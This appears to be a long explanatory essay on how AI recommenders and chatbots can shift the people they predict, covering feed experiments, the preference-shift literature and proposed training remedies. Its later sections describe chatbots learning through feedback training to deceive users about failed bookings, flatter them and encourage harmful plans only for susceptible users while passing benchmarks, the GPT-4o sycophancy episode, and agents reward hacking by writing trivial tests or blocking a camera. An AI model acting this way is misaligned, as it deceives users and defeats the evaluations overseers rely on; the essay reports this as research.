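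Hardt and colleagues had earlier derived a similar bound from published data on search advertising. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, a relative increase of 21%. The bound on P is only 0.0048 because people rarely click adverts. A figure for performative power is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome it refers to.

The study had only 85 volunteers, and the researchers had contacted all of them personally. However, the Commission's decision reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, so the result is probably not limited to this group.

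The experiment is strong evidence that the order of search results influences clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the first result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement they tried, so a search engine that predicted its top result would be the most popular would have been right each time. They describe these rankings as close to performatively stable, meaning that the clicks a ranking produces give its developer little reason to change it. Google's own order still seems to reflect relevance better than the alternatives, because the result Google ranked first drew more clicks in first place than other results did when they were put there.

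The experiment provides no evidence of selection, because the page was arranged at random rather than by a training procedure. It also does not show a lasting change in anyone's interests. The analysis assumes that a rearranged page does not affect the user's later searches.

*New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) looked at behaviour beyond single clicks. A Firefox extension replaced the new tab page and switched between four modes in blocks of five days, so the researchers could compare each participant's browsing across modes. Recommendations on this page made people explore less. This would presumably make them easier to predict, which would benefit a recommender, but here too the experimenters had chosen what people saw.

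### Changing the feed during an election

Clicks respond to a ranking within seconds, but political attitudes might respond more slowly, if at all. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied these attitudes during the 2020 US election with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December. Some kept the platforms' usual ranking algorithms, while others got a chronological feed with the newest posts first.

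People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Their political attitudes, including affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party), did not change significantly over the three months.

The ranking algorithms therefore influenced how much people used the platforms, which the companies that run them want to increase. The algorithms apparently did not need to change anyone's politics to do this. A feed can hold people's attention by accurately predicting which posts they will like, without changing what they like.

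Two related experiments also found no effect on polarisation. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news service, reports that this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and reduced participants' knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect their political attitudes. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed 23,377 users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. They saw more content from sources with opposing politics and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably.

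These results are evidence against the idea that changing one person's feed in these ways for a few months has a large effect on that person's politics. They do not show what years of exposure do, and three months with a different feed might not undo the effect of several years on Facebook. The participants in the chronological-feed experiment were also unusually heavy users. According to Scimex, those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time per day on the platform than the average American monthly user.

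Testing a feed on individuals can also miss its effect on what people post. If ranking rewards outrage, people may write more outraged posts, which everyone then sees, including people with chronological feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiment by Guess and colleagues could not capture this effect. The experiment changed the participants' feeds but left the rest of the platform the same, whereas the distribution map D(θ) describes what happens when everyone gets the new feed.

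### Fewer hostile posts, or more

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the number of hostile political posts that people saw on X. They described the experiment in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published it in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. For the first three days, the extension left every feed unaltered. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another. Each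 experiment had its own control group.

The participants joined in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 of them finished. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and their anger and sadness on a similar scale. The table compares each treatment group with its controls and gives 95% intervals for warmth.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
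|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, in the survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so either experiment alone would be modest evidence of influence. The two together are more convincing because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Warmth also changed similarly in short surveys inside the feed. Most participants noticed no effect on their use of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

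Piccardi and colleagues compare a two-degree change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Their study cannot show whether the change lasted, because the final survey took place the day after the treatment ended. In that survey, the changes in anger and sadness were no longer significant.

The evidence of benefit is much weaker. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reshares, and they think any real effect would be small. But in the second experiment, people who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%. Since even the doubling in reshares was not statistically significant, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that matters to a platform.

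A significant increase would not have settled the question either, because the treatment changed both the feed and the people. The researchers could have isolated the benefit from changing people by giving everyone the same feed after the treatment and checking whether those who had become more hostile used it more.

In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that maximises engagement might therefore show people hostile posts simply because they are political. This would make users more hostile, even though their hostility would not increase engagement.

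*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* examines an algorithm's own choices more directly. Twitter users reported how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left them with a worse view of their political opponents and a better view of their own side than tweets from a chronological feed did. So ranking by engagement can favour divisive content. Neither experiment tested whether it does so because users who have become more divided engage more.

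The results from X do not contradict those from Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues argue that earlier experiments changed feeds in more diffuse ways, for instance by reordering posts regardless of their content. The experiments also differed in platform, year and length of treatment. The X experiment adds evidence that the content of a feed can affect attitudes within ten days, at least temporarily.

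### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

In all of these experiments, people decided how to change the system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training itself favours by training chatbots on the reactions of simulated users. It mainly used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

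In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that such users might give. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, to make well-rated answers more likely. The updated chatbot went into the next round. In four settings, the best-rated behaviour was harmful:

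| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
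| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinions | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because the chatbot at first behaved well in almost every case, and with this training method new behaviour arises only through random variation in the chatbot's answers. Training also increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

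At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an honest answer, so Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, with descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

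Training on user approval favours a chatbot that gives harmful answers only to the users who approve of them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful answers, while the other 98% approve only of good ones. A chatbot that gives everyone good answers gets 98% approval, one that gives everyone harmful answers gets 2%, and one that tells the two groups apart and answers each accordingly gets 100%. The same ability to adapt to different users that makes a chatbot helpful also lets it gain the last two percentage points.

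A random check can miss such behaviour. If 2% of conversations involve susceptible users, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. A standard benchmark may do worse, because its prompts may contain no sign that a user is susceptible, in which case adding more prompts would not help. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on their chatbots. Training often barely changed the scores, even when every user rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% did, the therapy chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's.

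One of two remedies they also tried was to mix conventional safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have become more confident in a chatbot that was about as harmful as before.

The other remedy was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, although none of the versions tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This was harder for the filter to detect than a lie. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter detected much of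 the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained.

Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot to reason in writing before it answered, which it had not done in training. It nearly always justified harmful answers as being good for the user. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but do not treat it as proof that the chatbot intended to manipulate, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

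The experiment is direct evidence of selection, because the same models behaved much better before the feedback training and the harmful behaviour was concentrated on users who would reward it. The evidence that the chatbot influenced users differs between the settings. In the advice setting, it changed what simulated users did, and those who took the harmful step then gave better ratings in the rest of the conversation. In the booking setting, it gave users a false belief. In the therapy setting, users already wanted encouragement, so the chatbot only had to recognise them to get their approval and did not have to change them.

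All of this happened with simulated users. The researchers decided how a susceptible person would react, so the results concern what training does with such feedback, not how many real people would give it. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users give such feedback, which seems plausible. A real company would also use other training signals and might notice complaints.

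An experiment that trained a chatbot on real people in these settings would be costly and could harm them. Williams and colleagues instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made language models better at misleading the people who evaluated them on factual and coding questions. A paid evaluator should be harder to exploit than a user, because the model usually has no information about the evaluator, whereas a user's messages may reveal what will please them.

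The experiment also provides little evidence about slow changes in people, because its conversations had only one or two steps. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users a few months later. It updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

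OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. OpenAI had considered each change beneficial on its own, but initially assessed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

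Before release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' concerns.

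The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of these events, notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

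OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow problems of behaviour or personality to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models before release. It also planned to revise how it collected feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the withdrawal, so the two accounts cannot show how well they worked.

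### Had the users changed?

OpenAI's accounts show that the update changed the model and that the people in the A/B test seemed to like the result, but not that the model changed what those people liked. The simplest explanation is that users' approval was a poor proxy for the quality of an answer. People may already have been inclined to approve of agreeable answers, and the new reward signal gave this inclination more weight. The misleading headlines on the news site are a similar case.

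Induced change is also possible. Someone told every day that their ideas are brilliant might come to expect it and start giving ordinary answers a thumbs-down. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. That statement fits either explanation, because an answer can please people at first and annoy them later even if their standards stay the same.

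An experiment could distinguish a poor proxy from an induced change in users' tastes. Suppose a company randomly assigned users to a flattering or a balanced model for a month, then asked both groups to rate the same flattering answers. If 70% of each group approved, the month of flattery would have had no effect on ratings, and approval would have been a poor proxy from the start. If approval were 85% in the group that had used the flattering model and 70% in the other, the 15-point difference would be induced. The company would also have to follow up users who quit, since those who disliked flattery might have left. OpenAI's accounts describe no such comparison, and the update was live for only a few days, which left little time for tastes to change.

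The case for selection is stronger but still incomplete. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the new thumbs signal "likely" amplified the shift, as the simulations by Williams and colleagues would lead us to expect. But the update combined several changes, and neither account reports results for a model trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs signal. The simulations provide better evidence on this point because the researchers controlled the training, though the GPT-4o case has the advantage of real users.

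The A/B test was the only test that used real people, but it was not an independent check on this problem because user approval had also helped to train the model. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery raised approval, it would have improved the model's score both in training and in the test that informed the decision to release it.

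## Which induced changes are acceptable?

Most of us would object if a month with a flattering chatbot made people more likely to approve of flattery, but few would object if a month with a good teacher made them more likely to approve of careful arguments. The shift term could be the same size in both cases, because it measures only how the change in people affects the system's score. We therefore need a separate standard to decide whether the change is acceptable.

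### Four cases

A standard should give sensible answers in cases like these:

- A collision warning predicts a crash, so the driver brakes and the crash doesn't happen.
- A translation program mistranslates complicated sentences until its users learn to write simple ones.
- A news feed drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.
- A tutoring program gets a pupil who disliked mathematics to enjoy it.

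Suppose the warning system correctly identifies 100 impending crashes and drivers avoid 95 of them. This is an excellent result, but if we score the system by whether the predicted crashes occurred, its error rises from 0 to 95%. In the other three cases the system's task probably gets easier, yet most people would approve of the tutor and object to the news feed. The translation program is harder to judge. Its users might be glad to write more clearly, but might also feel cheated if they learned it could have translated their original sentences.

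Krueger and colleagues separate the collision warning from the news feed by whether the induced change serves the system's goal. Braking serves the goal of fewer collisions. The feed was meant to get better at predicting its existing readers, and driving them away does not improve those predictions. This test works if everyone agrees on the goal, but a pupil may want to finish quickly, the parents may want good marks, and the tutoring company may want the subscription renewed.

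### No change from a baseline

One possible standard is that a system should leave people as they would have been without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines a region of "safe shifts", for instance around the way users' preferences would change without the recommender's interference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that, in practice, this baseline was how users would change if they saw random recommendations. Users who see random recommendations may still change differently from users who see none.

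Whether an induced change is acceptable can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a pupil rates mathematics 4 out of 10 in September, and by June the rating would be 2 with no tutor, 6 with a human tutor and 6 with a tutoring program. The program raises the rating by 2 points compared with September, by 4 compared with no tutor, and not at all compared with a human tutor. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences relative to a baseline, and suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. If the limit were 3 points, the program would exceed it only if the baseline were no tutor.

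For some systems, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. A search engine has to put some result first, and whichever one it chooses will get more clicks.

Even with a clear baseline, the collision warning fails the standard, because the driver would have crashed without the system. We could avoid this by applying the standard only to changes in what people want, but then a system that curbed someone's growing addiction would fail it. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when someone is already on a harmful path.

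### Only the intended means

Krueger and colleagues argue that a performance measure specifies the goal but not which means of reaching it are acceptable. We could therefore accept a change only if it comes about through the intended means. This rule would allow the changes caused by a collision warning and a tutor, since the warning is supposed to make drivers brake and the tutor is supposed to interest pupils through explanations and exercises. It would rule out the change caused by the news feed, which was not supposed to become accurate by losing readers.

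Ideally, developers would assign a value to every possible means and side effect, but Krueger and colleagues consider this intractable in real settings. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops a narrower approach, where the designer marks part of the world, such as users' preferences, as "delicate". The agent then does not try to change that part, but still responds when something else changes it. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome a change in their preferences, and that causal analysis alone cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

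A more basic difficulty is that the designers' intentions may be bad. A translation company might decide that long sentences are too expensive to handle and deliberately mistranslate them until customers stop writing them. The program would then be changing how customers write by the means its designers intended.

### Asking people beforehand

Perhaps the people who will change should decide which changes are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin base their standard on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because many dishes contain them. A recommender that gave this researcher a taste for mushrooms would be beneficial.

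People also care how their preferences change. They generally like to develop their tastes through knowledge and experience, but not through manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict changes in a user's preferences could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch.

By this standard, the collision warning is acceptable, assuming that drivers want to avoid crashes. We can also use the standard to explain what is wrong with secretly training people to write simply. It is less helpful for judging the case of a nine-year-old who has no wish to enjoy mathematics.

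It also has a loophole, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. A recommender could first change someone's meta-preferences and then obtain their sincere consent to other changes in their preferences. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they don't know how hard it would be to change them.

Even genuine consent can lead to a bad result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, and he might well agree to this if asked first. But he would then hate the life, and would have to live with the decision after losing the ambition behind it.

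### Asking people afterwards

Kanwal and Tran include a standard called reflective endorsement. A change meets it if people, judging by their preferences at the end, would not rather things had gone differently in some readily available way. This works well for the tutor, since a pupil who objected at nine may be grateful at eighteen. It works less well for the news feed if the site surveys only its current readers, because the survey leaves out those the site drove away.

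The standard fails if the influence itself causes the person to approve of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

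In addition to relying on later approval, Kanwal and Tran would limit the total influence and forbid a system from making the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate. This would rule out misleading Alice about the risks, but not persuading her to care less about risks she understands.

### A model with changing rewards

These standards give different answers partly because they ask different versions of a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues at Berkeley, expresses this formally. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The paper's dynamic-reward version has these parts:

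- states s and actions a;
- cognitive states c, which include everything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a transition rule P(s′, c′ | s, c, a), which gives the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_c for each cognitive state.

We can evaluate any action from any cognitive state, even if the person was in a different state when the action was taken. The total reward is therefore undefined until someone chooses which state's evaluation to use at each step. If one policy is best when evaluated from every reachable cognitive state, it is the natural choice. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

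In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing them. Over three steps, starting from his natural state, the totals are:

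| Whose evaluation counts | Always leave Bob alone | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The third row is like a recommender that maximises total clicks, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Showing Bob the theories scores −100 in the first step and 100 in each of the next two. Over only two steps, it would score 0 in total, compared with 20 for leaving him alone.

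If natural Bob changed his reported objection from −100 to −1,000, leaving him alone would win again. But conspiracy-theorist Bob could then exaggerate in the other direction, and the contest would never end.

### Bob and Diana

Another example in the paper uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and objects.

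Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want the other system to leave Bob alone, though some would call the nudging paternalistic. But a rule based only on the structure and the rewards must treat the two cases alike. If our different reactions are right, the reason must be something the rewards leave out.

Whether an induced change is acceptable may depend on how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, and argues that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind these changes. A designer could add information about how changes come about to the model. Carroll and his colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in an open-ended setting such as social media.

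### Eight notions of alignment

The paper then compares eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts. The table shows what an optimal system would do if Bob starts in his natural state, Derek is ambitious and Diana is tired.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Leave alone | Influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | Influence |
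| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
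| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. From those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

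Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect Bob and Derek, but they also leave Diana on the sofa. The paper concludes that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. The examples are tiny and use invented rewards, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Real designers would also have to find out what the rewards are.

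Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always meets its first condition, so they expect it to recommend inaction in many real cases. It would presumably still allow the collision warning, because every version of the driver would rather not crash. But it recommends inaction when a person's earlier and later selves disagree, and designers most need advice in those cases.

### Leaving preferences alone or holding them fixed

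Initial reward does not guarantee that a system leaves people's preferences alone. Changing them would not change how the system is scored, but the system can still have an incentive to preserve them.

The paper illustrates this with a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a person and a robot work together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Suppose they start by enjoying only deliveries. After adding one onion, they would enjoy both tasks equally and might make fewer deliveries. A robot that maximises reward according to the person's initial preferences would therefore block them from adding an onion, even when adding one would raise the team's score.

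A robot that maximises real-time reward has the opposite incentive. Each soup needs three onions, so someone who enjoys adding onions has more chances for enjoyment, and the robot could block the deliveries until the person switched tasks. A robot with no incentive concerning the person's preferences would have no reason to do either.

This is why Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive to change preferences over adding an incentive to preserve them. A tutor with an incentive to preserve a pupil's preferences might hide a good book because it could change them. Regularly asking people for their current preferences might not solve this problem, because someone whom the system has kept from changing may repeat the old ones.

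However, removing the incentive does not prevent accidental changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* applied its method to the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. The method removed the incentive to manipulate users, but the experiment also showed that removing it does not guarantee safety in an unstable environment, so a news site would still have to monitor which readers were leaving.

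### Minimise influence or govern it?

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others worried about bias, although they disagreed about which way it ran. This minority objected to deliberate persuasion, which a developer can reduce without eliminating every effect on users.

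Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is natural and unavoidable, so designers should measure it and openly set limits on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues similarly observe that choosing a recommender means implicitly choosing to produce particular internal states in its users. Kanwal and Tran would apply stricter requirements to more influential systems, especially those that people use for a long time or that adapt to each user. They leave open what the baseline should be, how to measure a change in preferences and how much change to allow. Nobody could enforce the limits without first settling all three.

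The two views may suit different systems. People use a translation program to communicate, so they lose little if its influence on how they write is minimised. They use a tutor or a therapy chatbot partly because they want to change, so minimising its influence would make it less useful to them. The company that sells such a system should probably not be the only one setting limits on its influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that strong economic incentives will often conflict with users' well-being, and finds no easy answer even for designers who care only about that well-being.

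## What can designers do, and how well does it work?

Suppose a news site will let its recommender win readers over, but not drive away those whose clicks are hard to predict. It could change the training so that it no longer rewards the model for influencing readers, or estimate the influence and penalize the model for it. It could also test the model under more conditions and keep testing it after release. These remedies address different parts of the gap between test scores and deployed performance, so none can replace all the others.

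### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If developers reward a forecaster whenever its published forecasts come true, they also reward forecasts that make themselves come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a way to remove this incentive. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can only answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

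1. Someone asks for a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and then scores the answer.
3. In all other cases the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The score must be a proper scoring rule, such as the negative squared error, −(F − o)², whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle receives a score only when its answer is hidden, so the answer with the highest expected score is the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. A hidden answer cannot influence F, so manipulating readers cannot raise the oracle's score.

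Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. With the forecast hidden, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 0.7 times the original figure plus 0.6 times the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden earned 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and scoring an oracle on its published forecasts would have rewarded it for giving that figure.

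The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. By the formula, even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle misses each published profit by 30% of the original figure, which gives a mean squared error of about 19. The shift term remains, but training no longer rewards the oracle for exploiting it.

Whether this error matters depends on what the prediction is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out wrong because somebody acted on them. For example, a town needs a flood warning that assumes nobody will hear it, but an investor who wants to know next quarter's actual profit would get the wrong number from a prediction that made the same assumption.

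The oracle also learns slowly. If 1% of its answers are hidden, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training cases. The automatic scoring system must be able to determine the truth, and the oracle must be unable to influence that system. Asking whether a medical treatment will work produces a useful answer only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on what they read from the second.

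*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about incentives using a diagram in which the oracle's reward comes from an imagined world where nobody reads its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning.

A news site could imitate the design by showing random headlines on 1% of page views and training only on those clicks. But this would not undo the effects of earlier recommendations, so comparing several recommenders over many weeks could still act as an outer loop.

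### Ignoring one path to the reward

Path-specific objectives, which mark some part of the world as "delicate", allow a system to be scored in normal use while removing its incentive to change that part. A simple causal diagram for a news recommender has three paths from a recommendation to clicks:

```
recommendation ───────────────────> clicks
recommendation ──> loyalty ───────> clicks
recommendation ──> preferences ───> clicks
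```

In a diagram like this, a recommender can have an incentive to control readers' preferences only if a path runs from its recommendation through those preferences to its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* removes the arrow from recommendation to preferences. Its method scores each recommendation during training using the preferences that readers would have had under some default behaviour, and lets everything else respond normally. The score therefore measures how many clicks the recommendation would get if it did not affect preferences.

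The paper illustrates the effect with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns a reward of 10 and the long path earns 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

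The designer has to choose the default. She can simulate a policy she trusts, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze preferences at their present values. The paper tested all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Each reduced the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

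Some change remained under every method, and even a random recommender caused some, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. The paper therefore says that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. It compares a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. People's political views might not be stable in this sense. If the stories that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise them, a recommender would radicalise them even with no incentive to do so.

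How well this works also depends on what the designer marks as delicate. This experiment marked preferences but not loyalty, and loyalty changed as quickly as before. A site that copied this choice would still have an incentive to lose its type B readers.

The score is hard to calculate outside a simulation. It combines the clicks that follow from one recommendation with the preferences that would have followed from another, and no reader can supply both. According to the paper, experiments alone cannot determine the score beyond a single time step, although further assumptions may allow an approximation.

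### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

A designer may not know in advance what to mark as delicate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead limit how far ahead training can reward a plan. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a system uses early steps to set up an undeserved reward later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor, the two kinds of training maximise different totals at each step:

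- Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

To give the approval, an overseer judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. A MONA agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps that look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

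They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

| Setting | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text | Rewritten texts that hinted at nationality through their tone | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
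| An agent in a grid world pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice | The agent pushed in one box, as intended |

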